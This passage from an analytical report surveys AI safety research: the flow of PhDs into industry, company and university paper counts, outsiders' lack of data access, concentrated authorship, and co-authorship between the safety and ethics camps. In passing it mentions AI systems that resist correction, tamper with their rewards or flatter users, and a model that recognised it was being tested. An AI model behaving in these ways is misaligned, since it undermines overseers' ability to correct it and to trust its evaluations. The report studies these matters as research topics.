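The figures show that industry's intake of new PhDs has levelled off, but at a record high. They count only first jobs, so someone who took a two-year university post in 2024 and then joined a company in 2026 would still appear under academia.

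Computing as a whole shows no such reversal. The Computing Research Association follows 63 North American departments that have reported every year since 2020. Industry's share of their new PhDs went from 60.4% in 2020 to 61.4% in 2025. The number of computer science doctorates from these departments rose by about half over the same period, so many more people went to companies.

Figures on established researchers are older and less complete. Ahmed and colleagues report that by the late 2010s, AI faculty were leaving universities for industry at about eight times the 2006 rate. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) cites a study of publication records in which a quarter of AI researchers at five leading institutions moved to industry. Researchers often move in both directions, so counting only departures overstates the permanent loss.

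### 438 papers against 255

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) provides a more relevant measure by comparing counts of safety papers from five companies and six American universities. The companies were Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the universities were Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington.

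The team searched OpenAlex for papers from January 2020 to March 2025 whose titles or abstracts used terms such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer". OpenAlex had no papers from Anthropic and few from OpenAI, so they added research from both companies' websites. This gave them 9,439 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images.

They then kept papers with at least one word from a list that included "safety", "bias", "evaluation" and "testing", which removed about half. A language model checked the remaining papers and kept 1,178 on "safety and reliability". The definition covers work that identifies or reduces harms from AI, or makes models safer and more reliable, before or after release. It includes fairness and policy as well as alignment, so it is much broader than the definition used for the narrow count of conference papers.

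Many of these papers have authors at several institutions, so the team used fractional counting to divide the credit. If a paper has three authors, one each at OpenAI, Stanford and the University of Toronto, then OpenAI and Stanford each get credit for a third of a paper, where a simple count would give each a whole one. The comparison leaves out the remaining third because Toronto is not one of the eleven institutions. The team divided citations the same way, so if 90 later papers cite this one, OpenAI and Stanford get 30 citations each.

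The method ignores the order of authors, so a student who ran every experiment gets the same credit as a professor who commented on the draft. It also counts only one affiliation per author, and the eleven chosen institutions take priority. If the Toronto author also worked at Google, Google would get that author's entire third of the credit.

| | Six universities | Five companies |
|---|---|---|
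| Safety and reliability papers, simple count | 795 | 383 |
| Safety and reliability papers, fractional count | 438 | 255 |
| All generative AI papers, fractional count | 3,578 | 1,527 |
| Safety's share of those papers | 12% | 17% |
| Citations to all generative AI papers | 78,858 | 119,845 |
| Citations per paper | 22 | 78 |

Fractional counting lowers the universities' total by 45% and the companies' by 33%, which raises the companies' share of safety papers from 33% to 37%. Company researchers apparently make up a larger share of the authors on their papers than university researchers do on theirs. Strauss and colleagues also found surprisingly little joint work between the two groups. In the conference count, however, company researchers often contributed to papers led by other organisations, many of which may be outside the six universities.

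The five companies produced 255 safety papers, more than half as many as the 438 from six of the strongest American universities. This comparison can't show how the whole field divides between companies and universities, because it leaves out every other university in the world. Using its own very broad definition of AI safety, ETO finds that eight of the ten organisations with the most AI safety articles from 2019 to 2024 are universities or public research bodies. Carnegie Mellon comes first with 646 articles and Tsinghua University in Beijing second with 588.

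Publication counts may also be getting worse as a measure of what companies do. Google DeepMind's count of public papers on generative AI fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. The company may be holding back research for competitive reasons, and it has also taken on responsibility for Google's Gemini products. But counts also fell at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which have no such products to protect. Slow cataloguing of recent papers could explain part of all these drops.

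### What companies study and what they leave out

Strauss and colleagues used a language model to sort each safety paper into one of eight categories. Company research is concentrated in two of them, "alignment" and "testing and evaluation", and both grew quickly. Alignment here covers only work done before a model's release. Testing and evaluation includes benchmarks and audits.

Companies published little on policy and governance, or on risks that appear after deployment, such as addictive chatbots and the use of AI for fraud. They also published little on the safety of AI agents, which act with some independence, despite the boom in these products. Research on ethics and bias now comes almost entirely from universities.

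The team also searched all the generative AI papers for words connected with particular risks and settings. These are the fractional counts:

| Subject | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Medical settings | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 28 | 24 |
| Persuasion, flattery and other effects on behaviour | 16 | 6 |
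| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 | 5 |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 15 | 7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |

Together these subjects account for 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'. By this measure, the universities do only slightly better than the companies, whose neglect Strauss and colleagues call severe. The gap is much wider for medicine and misinformation, where universities published about six times as many papers as companies, compared with 2.3 times as many across all generative AI research. Companies nearly matched the universities on accuracy, which matters to anyone selling a chatbot.

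The search terms were narrow. For medical settings they were "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so the search could easily miss a paper about patients and diagnoses. Each paper could also go into only one of the eight categories. Several well-known papers on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear, went into alignment and other categories, although anyone who uses a chatbot can run into it. The low count for risks after deployment therefore partly reflects how the papers were sorted.

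Strauss and colleagues suggest two causes for the pattern. First, a company has little commercial reason to publish evidence that its product harms people, especially when that evidence could appear in a lawsuit. Second, existential risk research treats the model itself as the source of danger and so directs attention to alignment. The counts can't separate these causes or distinguish a subject that a company ignores from one it studies privately. For example, only four papers in the collection deal with moderation and filtering, though every large chatbot company has to do both every day.

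### The case for safety research inside companies

A safety researcher at a company works on systems that hundreds of millions of people use, and can sometimes fix the problems they find. If an outsider discovers that a training method makes a model deceptive, the company has to believe the result and act on it before the problem is fixed. People who worry mainly about extinction may also think companies have chosen the right research subjects, because they consider aligning the most capable models more important than studying advertising, and companies have those models.

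Other researchers also cite company work heavily. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the six universities. Strauss and colleagues tested whether companies lead in citations across generative AI because of the subjects they study. After controlling for subject, they found that a university paper had at most a 1 or 2% chance of being among the most cited 1% of papers, while a company paper had a chance of up to 9%.

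*Who is leading in AI?* (2023) cites a finding that AI articles with company authors receive about twice as many citations as others.

Only a few companies have this advantage, however. In ETO's data, the company with the most AI safety articles averages 199.5 citations per article, compared with 90.3 for Carnegie Mellon. Microsoft averages 99.7. But Amazon averages 59 and IBM 45, below MIT and Stanford, which both average more than 70.

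A company's citation total can also depend on one paper. In their comparison, Strauss and colleagues accidentally left out the roughly 13,000 citations to OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions. Including them would have raised OpenAI's total by nearly three quarters.

Citations show that other researchers use a piece of work, but not why. Many people cite a company's paper because they ran an experiment on the company's model. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* also finds that papers funded by large technology companies are more insular in what they cite and favour recent work, so some of their citations come from the same group of papers. The original idea may also have come from a university, as ideas that companies later developed at scale often did.

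The case for safety research inside companies is strongest for technical work on the newest models. It is weaker for judging whether a company's own product is safe, because the company has a stake in the answer and can decide whether to publish it.

### What outsiders cannot study

Independent researchers rarely see companies' records of how people use their AI systems, reports of safety incidents, the data and methods behind a model's final training, or the results of internal tests. Each gap makes different questions impossible to answer.

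Without usage records, nobody outside the company can tell whether people become more dependent on a chatbot over several months. A laboratory study could follow a few hundred volunteers, but they would know that researchers were watching them.

Incident reports matter because outsiders mostly hear about failures that reach the press. Suppose journalists find 20 cases in which a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice. That would be 2 known failures per 100,000 medical questions if people had asked it a million, but 2 per 1,000 if they had asked 10,000. Only the company knows how many questions people asked, and it may also know of failures the journalists missed.

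Knowing how a model was trained would help explain why it behaves as it does. An outsider can show that a chatbot flatters its users, but to find out whether training on human ratings caused this, they would need the ratings, or at least versions of the model from before and after that training. Outsiders also can't easily check a company's claim that a new safeguard blocks nearly all harmful requests unless they have the list of requests the company used to test it.

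Even testing the public version can mislead researchers, because the ChatGPT and Claude apps have safeguards that may be absent when another business connects to the same model through an API. A researcher who uses the API could find failures that app users never meet, while one who tests the app could miss failures in other businesses' products. Clio, Anthropic's tool for analysing conversations while protecting users' privacy, covered people using Anthropic's own app but not business customers who use the API.

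Developers have become more secretive about training. In 2020, about half of notable models came with open training code. By 2025, only 4 of 95 had fully open code. Developers also did not disclose the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the length of training for several of the largest models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

### What access schemes can change

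Outside researchers already have some access to companies' models. After API access, the most common form of release in 2025 was publishing the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) with no restrictions on their use. Researchers can study the inner workings of such a model and retrain it, which is enough for much interpretability research, but they learn nothing about how the public uses it. Some companies also form partnerships with universities, but these typically give very limited access and require the company's approval before publication.

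Public computing centres would let academics train larger models of their own, but would not give them companies' incident reports. Ahmed and colleagues pointed to an American proposal for a national research cloud with public datasets. They thought universities needed enough capacity to audit companies' models or build alternatives in the public interest, not any particular share of AI research.

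Strauss and colleagues propose three levels of access to the records themselves. Approved academics would receive limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. Companies would supply usage records with enough random noise to hide any individual, logs of what the system did at each step, and a description of each model version and its training. Researchers could then connect a change in the system's behaviour to the version that introduced it.

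They compare the plan to the reports that American banks must file on suspicious transactions. The law protects banks that report in good faith, and AI companies would need similar protection because the records could be used against them in court. Companies already use much of the necessary software to monitor their own systems. But the team's estimate that sharing the records would take minimal effort looks optimistic, since removing private information from millions of conversations is difficult. Strauss and his three co-authors all work at the AI Disclosures Project, which advocates this kind of openness.

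Government testers get a different kind of access. Their tests, such as the UK AI Security Institute's network-attack test of Claude Mythos Preview, show what a model can do under set conditions, but not how often its safeguards fail when ordinary people use it.

Embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work within a company, could examine a model before its release, read internal incident reports and ask engineers why a test gave an odd result. How much the public learned would depend on who chose and paid the evaluators, whether the company could end the arrangement, and whether they could publish criticism without its permission.

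An embedded evaluator's findings would also be harder to check than a study of shared records. A hundred research groups with the same sample of conversations can catch each other's mistakes, but if only two evaluators have seen the evidence and both have signed confidentiality agreements, everyone else has to rely on their judgement.

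## How few authors write the literature and link its parts

Small groups of authors wrote most of the papers on two of the ten subjects in existential risk research. AI safety research looks much less concentrated, at least when it is defined broadly. But a few people write a large share of the papers in almost any academic field, so these findings need to be compared with other fields.

### How unequal authorship usually is

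The simplest measure of concentration is the most prolific authors' share of the literature, which depends on whether a study counts papers or author credits (one for each name on each paper). Suppose a professor writes ten papers, each with a different group of four students who never publish again. She is one of 41 authors, and her name is on all ten papers, but she holds only ten of the 50 author credits, or 20%.

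Lotka's law describes the whole distribution, from people with one paper to people with hundreds. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka looked at how much chemists and physicists had published. Coile (1977), in *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity*, gives his result: the number of people with n papers is about 1/n² of the number with one. As a formula:

share of authors with n papers = C / nᵃ

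The exponent a is about 2, and C is the share of authors with a single paper. For all the shares to add up to 100%, C has to be 6/π², or about 61%. Of 1,000 authors, about 608 would have one paper, 152 would have two, 68 three and 38 four. A higher exponent means fewer prolific authors.

The table below applies the law, with an exponent of 2, to 1,000 authors who have at most 30 papers each.

| Papers per author | Number of authors | Share of author credits |
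|---|---|---|
| 1 | 620 | 25% |
| 2 to 4 | 263 | 27% |
| 5 to 9 | 72 | 19% |
| 10 to 30 | 45 | 29% |

The 45 most prolific authors together have more authorship credits than the 620 who wrote one paper each. Such an uneven distribution is common across academic fields, so it doesn't by itself show that a small group dominates one.

The result depends heavily on the limit of 30 papers per author. If authors could have up to 300, those with ten or more would still be only 6% of authors, but they would hold 55% of the credits. Lotka's own data are weakest for the most prolific authors. Bensman and Smolinsky (2016), in *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity*, reconstructed his method and found that he had ignored the counts above 30 papers for chemists and above 17 for physicists. This left out about 17% of the chemists' papers. The most prolific chemist, the Swiss biochemist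 Emil Abderhalden, had 346.

Lotka took his sample of chemists from a ten-year index of *Chemical Abstracts*, using only surnames beginning with A or B. Of those 6,891 chemists, 57.9% had one paper. The best-fitting exponent was 1.888 for chemists and 2.021 for physicists. He credited only the senior author of a joint paper, so his figures are a poor measure of junior researchers' output. He estimated the exponents by fitting a straight line to a graph with logarithmic scales, which statisticians no longer consider a reliable way to identify this kind of distribution.

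Later tests have had mixed results. *Testing Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity in the Scholarly Publications* (2021) describes earlier findings that dentistry fits an exponent of exactly 2 and that nutrition research in Bangladesh doesn't follow the law. *A Single Journal Study* (2013) gives an exponent of 2.85 for a Malaysian computer science journal, where 78.5% of the 424 authors had written only one article. Some had surely published elsewhere, so counting articles in a single journal understates authors' output. *A Review of Theory and Practice in Scientometrics* (2015) points out that the law also ignores how people's output changes over their careers.

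The same review gives a stronger rule from the historian of science Derek de Solla Price, who proposed that half the papers in a field come from a number of authors equal to the square root of the total. In a field of 1,000 authors, 32 people would write half the papers. In the table above, the 32 most prolific authors hold only about 24% of the credits.

Real fields vary widely:

- In science as a whole, fewer than 1% of about 15 million authors published something every year from 1996 to 2011. Ioannidis, Boyack and Klavans (2014), in *Estimates of the Continuously Publishing Core in the Scientific Workforce*, found that this group accounted for 41.7% of all papers.
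- In research on online medical consultations, 2.1% of 14,660 authors had at least three publications, and they contributed to about 24% of the total, according to *Global trends and thematic evolution in online consultation with digital health technologies*.
- In research on climate change communication, *Dispersion and Disparity* counts 16 core authors, who wrote 5.7% of the papers between 2000 and 2021.

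These core groups are not directly comparable, because each study chose its own cut-off and the groups range from 16 to about 150,000 people. But none of them wrote even half of the papers in its field.

### The most prolific authors on existential risk

Jehn and colleagues ranked authors by how many documents they had written across all ten clusters in the literature on existential and global catastrophic risk. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after a catastrophe, ranked highest. Many of the other most prolific authors also work on food security. Baum is the dominant author in the cluster of foundational works, and Milan Ćirković has written a lot both in that cluster and on AI.

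In the foundational and food security clusters, a small group of authors wrote most of the documents. Authorship is more concentrated there than in any of the fields above, but these clusters are also far smaller. The ten clusters contain 1,105 documents, or about 110 each on average. Research on food security only became a separate cluster in 2015. One team publishing six papers a year since then could have written half of an average-sized cluster by mid-2024, when the review team ran its search.

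The search terms probably make food security research look more concentrated than it is. Researchers at the University of Helsinki study food shocks large enough to count as global catastrophes but don't call them that, so the search missed their work. It also missed some work by the people who dominate the cluster, including a paper on growing seaweed for food after a nuclear war. The finding therefore applies to people who present their food research as work on global catastrophe, a far smaller group than those who study how food supplies can fail.

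No small group dominates the AI cluster in this way. About a quarter of each year's publications on existential and global catastrophic risk are about AI, and their subjects include military technology, public administration and the legal status of machines. Many people can contribute without making AI risk their main subject. For example, a law professor who writes a single article on AI and human extinction makes the cluster less concentrated.

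The AI cluster also leaves out much of the technical work. Jehn and colleagues cite a 2022 study that found that only a small fraction of AI alignment research had appeared in traditional academic outlets. Much of the rest was on websites such as the AI Alignment Forum. A few people might write most of the posts on a forum even if journal authorship is widely spread, so the result for the cluster can't be assumed to hold for AI safety as a whole.

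Writing the most papers is also different from having the most influence. Jehn and colleagues consider Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and Ćirković the most influential researchers in the field, based mainly on citations to the three researchers' best-known works. A single widely read book can have more influence than dozens of articles. A ranking by number of papers will make a field look more diverse than it is if its many authors all take their definitions from the same two or three people.

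Many of the most prolific authors work or worked at four organisations: the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the now closed Future of Humanity Institute. Two of the review's nine authors work at ALLFED and three at the Cambridge centre, and both Baum and Denkenberger commented on drafts. The team had to judge which clusters were relevant, and people tend to recognise the relevance of work they know. However, they published their data and code, and they had little to gain from reporting that their own field depends on so few people.

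### Countries and gender

Authors in the United States and Britain write about 60% of the publications on existential and global catastrophic risk. Those in Germany, Australia and Canada also write a substantial number, but few authors come from outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. One reason is that the main institutes and nearly all the conferences are American or British, so a researcher in Brazil or Indonesia would have few colleagues nearby and a long flight to most meetings.

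About 75% of the authors are men, and none of the ten most prolific is a woman. The share of men is about 85% in the food security cluster, and men also clearly outnumber women in the clusters on foundations, AI and risk management. Only the clusters on pandemics and biotechnology are close to balanced.

The team used software to guess each author's gender from their first name. This method can't identify non-binary people, and it can misclassify people whose names are common among both men and women. But such errors are unlikely to turn an even split into a three-to-one ratio, and with only ten people at the top of the ranking, the team could easily have noticed a wrong guess there.

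The all-male top ten is weaker evidence of a further barrier to women than it might seem. If 25% of authors are women and the ten were a random draw, the chance of getting no women would be about 6% (0.75 to the power of ten). If all ten came from the food security cluster, where only 15% of authors are women, the chance would be about 20%. Many of the most prolific authors do work on food security, so the lack of women at the top could largely reflect their scarcity in that cluster. The calculation is rough, because prolific authors often write together and so are not independent draws. It also does not explain why so few women work on the subject. Jehn and colleagues suggest that the field inherited its imbalance from philosophy and the technical sciences, and that professional networks and a shortage of senior women help maintain it.

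### The broad AI safety literature

Under a much broader definition of AI safety, which includes work on bias, explainability and reliability, the literature has no comparable centre. In ETO's data for 2019 to 2024, these ten organisations have the most English-language articles:

| Organisation | Articles |
|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | 646 |
| Tsinghua University | 588 |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 494 |
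| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | 452 |
| Stanford University | 445 |
| University of California, Berkeley | 412 |
| Google (presumably; the row has no name) | 363 |
| Georgia Institute of Technology | 358 |
| Technical University of Munich | 340 |
| Microsoft | 326 |

Together they have 4,424 article credits, or about 8% of the roughly 56,000 articles in the data.

That percentage needs two corrections, one down and one up. Joint articles count once for each organisation, so the ten contributed to fewer than 4,424 separate articles. ETO also doesn't know every author's affiliation. If a fifth of the 56,000 articles had no usable affiliation, the ten organisations' total would equal about 10% of the rest. Neither correction is likely to change the general picture.

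Each of these organisations also employs many researchers, so the share of the ten most prolific individuals must be far below 8%. None of the four organisations at the centre of existential risk research is on the list.

Much-cited research is more concentrated than the literature as a whole. In ETO's smaller set of about 5,500 articles, American papers average 235 citations, compared with 48 for all American papers on AI safety. The ten organisations with the most articles in the set have 973 credits, or about 18%. The American share is 30%, compared with 21% in the whole literature, and the Chinese share is 16%, compared with 12%. A new researcher who starts with the best-known papers will therefore encounter a narrower group of institutions.

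China is quickly catching up with the United States in yearly output of AI safety articles. Between 2019 and 2024, Chinese output grew 365% and American output grew 66%. If both grew at a steady rate, China's yearly output would have risen from about 460 articles to 2,100, and the United States' from about 1,500 to 2,500. China's total for the whole period is 57% of the American total, but its yearly output would have reached about 85% of the American figure by 2024. Adding articles published only in Chinese would narrow the gap further. India's output grew even faster, by 1,481%, and India has 4% of the articles, about the same as Britain.

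American and British authors contribute about 60% of the work on existential risk but at most 25% of AI safety articles in this broad sense. The difference comes partly from the subject and partly from the search method, since ETO's classifier also finds papers that never mention global catastrophe.

### Whether safety and ethics researchers write together

A field with many authors can still depend on a few of them to connect its parts. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) looks for authors who connect AI safety, which it associates with technical control and existential risk, to AI ethics, which it associates with fairness, accountability and present harms.

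The researchers began with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences, mostly on machine learning and language processing. They kept papers that contained at least one of 216 keywords and then asked a language model whether each paper was mainly about AI safety or AI ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. When two people checked a sample of 120 decisions, each agreed with the model on more than 90% of them.

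The keywords also determined which side a paper belonged to. "Jailbreaking" and "interpretability" were safety terms, while "data privacy" and "misinformation" were ethics terms. A paper with only safety terms counted as purely about safety, and one with both kinds counted as mixed. A study of how people trick chatbots into writing false news could easily count as mixed, even if everyone involved considered it security research. By this method, 44.6% of the papers were purely about safety, 45.9% were purely about ethics and 9.5% were mixed.

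About 78% of the authors had only one paper in the collection, compared with 61% under Lotka's law. By this measure, authorship is no more concentrated than usual, and may be less so. But the collection covers only six years of a fast-growing subject, so many authors had not had time to write a second paper. It also includes every student on every paper, whereas Lotka counted only senior authors.

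Roytburg and Miller excluded authors with only one paper from their co-authorship network, which reduced it to 4,564 people. Of these, 27% had written only on safety, 22% had written only on ethics, and the other 51% were mixed. The mixed group is surprisingly large for a study that describes a schism, although one mixed paper is enough to put someone in it.

#### Why 83.1% is higher than both of its parts

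In the network, 83.1% of links joined members of the same group, a measure called homophily. If two groups of equal size chose their co-authors at random, the share would be about 50%. Roytburg and Miller also found that homophily was significantly higher than in randomised versions of the network. These results are good evidence that people mostly write with others in their own group.

Oddly, the figure was only 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. An overall percentage would normally lie between the percentages for its parts. Here it doesn't, because a link between the groups counts once in the overall total but appears in the totals of both groups. These invented numbers give the same results:

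| | Links within the group | Links between the groups | Homophily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 277 | 100 | 277 of 377, or 73.5% |
| Ethics | 214 | 100 | 214 of 314, or 68.2% |
| Both together | 491 | 100 | 491 of 591, or 83.1% |

The 100 links between the groups are the same links in every row. All three percentages are correct, but they measure different things. Of all the links, 83.1% are within one group. Of the links that involve a safety researcher, 73.5% are between two safety researchers.

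The arithmetic works only if there are two groups, so it is unclear how Roytburg and Miller treated the mixed authors. Leaving them out can't be the whole explanation. An author with only safety papers can't have written one with an author who has only ethics papers, so without mixed authors there would be no links between the groups and homophily would be 100%. Roytburg and Miller may have assigned each mixed author to the side with more of that person's keywords, but they don't explain this step. Their statement that over four in five collaborations are between people "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics" is therefore hard to accept as it stands.

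They also don't compare safety and ethics with other pairs of subjects. Researchers usually write with people in their own laboratory, who tend to study similar things. Homophily might be just as high between computer vision and language processing, though few people would say there is a schism between those two fields.

#### How far apart the two groups are

Another test counts how many pairs of authors a short chain of co-authors can connect. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher were connected. If the labels had been random, the figure would have been 21.5%. This supports the idea of a divide, but the figures within each group complicate it:

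| Pair of authors | Connected within 3 steps | Within 5 steps | Within 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in safety | 4.1% | 23.6% | 40.0% |
| Both in ethics | 2.3% | 15.0% | 29.5% |
| One in each | 1.8% | 16.9% | 33.8% |

An ethics researcher is more likely to be connected within five or seven steps to a random safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. Ethics research apparently consists of many small circles with little contact between them, while safety researchers form a denser network. Some of the distance between the two groups may therefore come from divisions within ethics research.

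### The authors who connect the two groups

Roytburg and Miller then measured how many of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers ran through the best-connected authors. The top 1% of authors, about 46 people, were on 58.0% of these chains, and the top 5%, about 228 people, were on 88.1%.

Well-connected people are on many shortest paths in any network, just as a large airport is on many routes between small towns. Roytburg and Miller made two kinds of randomised network to find out how much of the concentration had to do with safety and ethics.

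In one comparison, they kept every link but randomly reassigned the labels of safety researcher and ethics researcher. The top 1% were then on 52.9% of the shortest paths between the two groups. In the other, they kept each author's number of links but changed whom the links went to. This breaks up laboratories and long-standing teams, and the figure fell to 38.3%.

The three figures allow a rough breakdown of the 58.0%:

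- About 38 percentage points would arise in any network where some people have far more co-authors than others.
- About 15 points come from the way real researchers cluster in teams. A team with one well-connected member has to go through that person to reach almost anyone outside.
- About 5 points come from the division between safety and ethics.

The last gap is statistically significant but small. The top 1% connect safety with ethics mainly because they connect researchers of all kinds. Most of them probably don't specialise in bringing the two groups together, and a similar elite might link any two topics at these conferences.

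The paper's abstract misstates this result by attributing more than 85% of all bridging connections to 5% of papers. The 88.1% figure is for the top 5% of authors, and it is a share of shortest paths rather than connections. One link can be on thousands of shortest paths, and routes only one step longer aren't counted.

#### Taking away the best-connected authors

Roytburg and Miller then removed authors from the network, starting with those who had the most co-authors. After they removed 100, the share of shortest paths that ran through the top 1% fell to 0.0%. They take this as evidence that exchange between safety and ethics is extremely fragile.

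The same share also fell to 0.0% in both kinds of randomised network. The likely reason is that the top 1% is a fixed list of about 46 people, all of whom had gone by then. Nobody can be on a path through a network after leaving it, so this result says nothing about fragility. The figures for the top 5% are more informative:

| Authors removed | Real network | Shuffled labels | Rewired links |
|---|---|---|---|
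| None | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 50 | 84.9% | 82.5% | 63.4% |
| 100 | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 150 | 64.3% | 59.8% | 28.9% |
| 200 | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

After 200 removals, the share had fallen by 37 percentage points in the real network, by 39 with shuffled labels and by 59 with rewired links. Roytburg and Miller's own figures therefore show the real network declining more slowly than the randomised ones, although they write that it declined much faster.

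Homophily gives better evidence that a few people matter. It rose from 83.1% to 85.8% after they removed the 100 best-connected authors, about 2% of the network, and to 90.7% after they removed 400, almost 9%. The share of links between safety and ethics fell from 16.9% to 14.2% and then to 9.3%, so the best-connected authors had more than their share of these links. But it is hard to imagine 400 people leaving at once, and removing 100 had a much smaller effect.

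A more useful test would remove the authors with the most links between safety and ethics, however many co-authors they had overall. Someone with five co-authors, three of them in the other field, could matter more to the exchange between the two fields than the head of a large laboratory who has a hundred co-authors. A co-authorship network would still omit links between people who read each other's papers or argue at conferences but never publish together.

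### AI safety beyond existential risk

Many researchers work on neither extinction, the concern of the safety camp, nor present harms, the concern of the ethics camp. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed mainly peer-reviewed research and found that most AI safety work deals with practical problems in existing systems.

They searched two large databases, Web of Science and Scopus, for AI papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords. They also followed references from 11 influential papers. They found 2,783 candidates with the two methods and kept 383 after reading them. To be kept, a paper had to include a clear need for safe AI in its motivation and have results that applied beyond one narrow use.

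They then sorted the papers into eight types of risk. From most to least common, these were:

1. Noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training data.
2. Lack of monitoring, including systems whose workings nobody can inspect.
3. System misspecification, where designers misunderstand what a system is for.
4. Lack of control enforcement, including goals that conflict with human preferences.
5. Unsafe exploration, where a system tries something harmful while it learns.
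6. Adversarial attacks, which use inputs designed to cause errors.
7. Changing conditions that no longer match the training data.
8. Undesirable behaviour, including machines that resist correction or tamper with their own rewards.

The few papers that directly discuss existential risk are in the last and smallest group, which also includes mathematical work on how a perfectly rational machine might behave. The largest group of methods consists of algorithms that researchers built and tested, for example to classify images correctly despite errors in the data.

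Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a continuation of safety engineering in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They worry that equating the field with work on existential risk could drive away researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and lead people who doubt existential risk to oppose safety measures in general. They don't argue that existential risk is unimportant.

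Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's search favoured this conclusion. "Robust" is a standard word in statistics for methods that tolerate bad data, so it was bound to bring in papers on noise and outliers. They included no search term for extinction, catastrophe or deception. The databases also exclude most preprints and all forum posts. They acknowledge this, and tried to recover some influential preprints by following references. The search ended on 1 November 2023, just before the largest increase in conference papers on the misalignment of advanced systems.

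The review is good evidence that peer-reviewed research described as safety research covered much more than existential risk up to 2023. It can't show what share of all AI safety work concerned existential risk, because so much of that work was outside the databases.

It also gives reason to doubt that the field has only two camps. The largest group of related terms in the 383 papers was about people and society, including trust, accountability and health, which Roytburg and Miller would mostly associate with ethics. An engineer who wants a medical system to cope with bad data and treat patients fairly would use the vocabulary of both camps, and may have no interest in their dispute. Such people could be a good part of the 51% of repeat authors whom Roytburg and Miller classed as mixed.

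## How researchers acquire skills from several disciplines

Some questions about AI risk, such as whether a company should release a new model, are too broad for any single discipline. Developers have begun to support such decisions with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators in nuclear power and other hazardous industries have written them for decades. Anyone who judges one for an AI model has to know something about machine learning, security, statistics, risk analysis, law and how organisations behave.

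### What it takes to judge a safety case

Suppose a developer claims that its new model can't help an amateur make a biological weapon. The developer argues that the model refuses dangerous requests, that hired testers failed to get around this safeguard, and that thieves could not steal the model and remove it. A reviewer would face at least these questions:

| Field | Question | What a non-specialist can learn | What needs a specialist |
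|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Did the tests reveal everything the model can do? | To read test results and notice missing tests | Retraining the model to look for hidden abilities |
| Security | Could someone bypass the safeguard or steal the model? | The common kinds of attack | Attacking the model and inspecting the company's systems |
| Statistics | How much do the failed attacks prove? | Sample sizes and margins of error | Handling attempts that are not independent |
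| Risk analysis | How likely is misuse, and how much harm would it do? | To follow a chain of probabilities | Estimating each probability |
| Law | What does the developer have to show? | The main legal duties | Applying them to a disputed case |
| Organisational studies | Would managers delay the release after a bad result? | How earlier industrial accidents happened | Interviewing staff and reading internal records |

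Interpreting the results of a security test also requires statistics. Suppose testers made 300 attempts and all of them failed. If each attempt had a chance p of succeeding, the chance of 300 failures would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 1%. The tests therefore rule out only success rates above about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If real attackers made 10,000 attempts, about 100 could still succeed.

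Anyone with some school mathematics can learn that calculation in an afternoon, but knowing when it fails is harder. The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that real attackers resemble the testers. A security specialist would object that attackers copy whatever works, so one success can lead to thousands. A machine-learning specialist would ask whether the model recognised that it was being tested, as Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes did.

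The next step is to estimate the harm a model's abilities could cause. The Centre for the Governance of AI's (GovAI) *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes one such estimate by Luca Righetti, then a GovAI researcher. He assumed that AI raised by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates able to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and that it also helped them plan an attack. He concluded that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year.

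Dividing those deaths by the increase in probability gives roughly 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. A careful reader can do that division, but only people who have grown viruses can say whether the 10-point increase is realistic, and judging the death toll takes an epidemiologist.

Researchers need law and organisational studies because a safety case also has to work inside a real company. California, New York and the EU have introduced legal requirements for developers. GovAI researchers have raised concerns about company policies that allow weaker safeguards once a competitor has released a comparable model. A reviewer who checked only the technical evidence could approve safeguards that the company was free to drop later.

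One diligent person could probably learn everything in the third column of the table, but nobody could keep up the skills in the fourth column across all six fields, since several of them are full-time careers. Some of that knowledge is also unavailable to outsiders. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that building safeguards into a commercial model can't be studied outside the leading companies. A team can also have someone other than a test's designer judge it.

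### Interactional expertise and trading zones

A team of specialists still needs people who can understand each other. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists of science Harry Collins and Robert Evans called this ability interactional expertise, which is enough command of a discipline's language to discuss the work with specialists without being able to do it. They distinguished it from contributory expertise, the ability to do the discipline's work.

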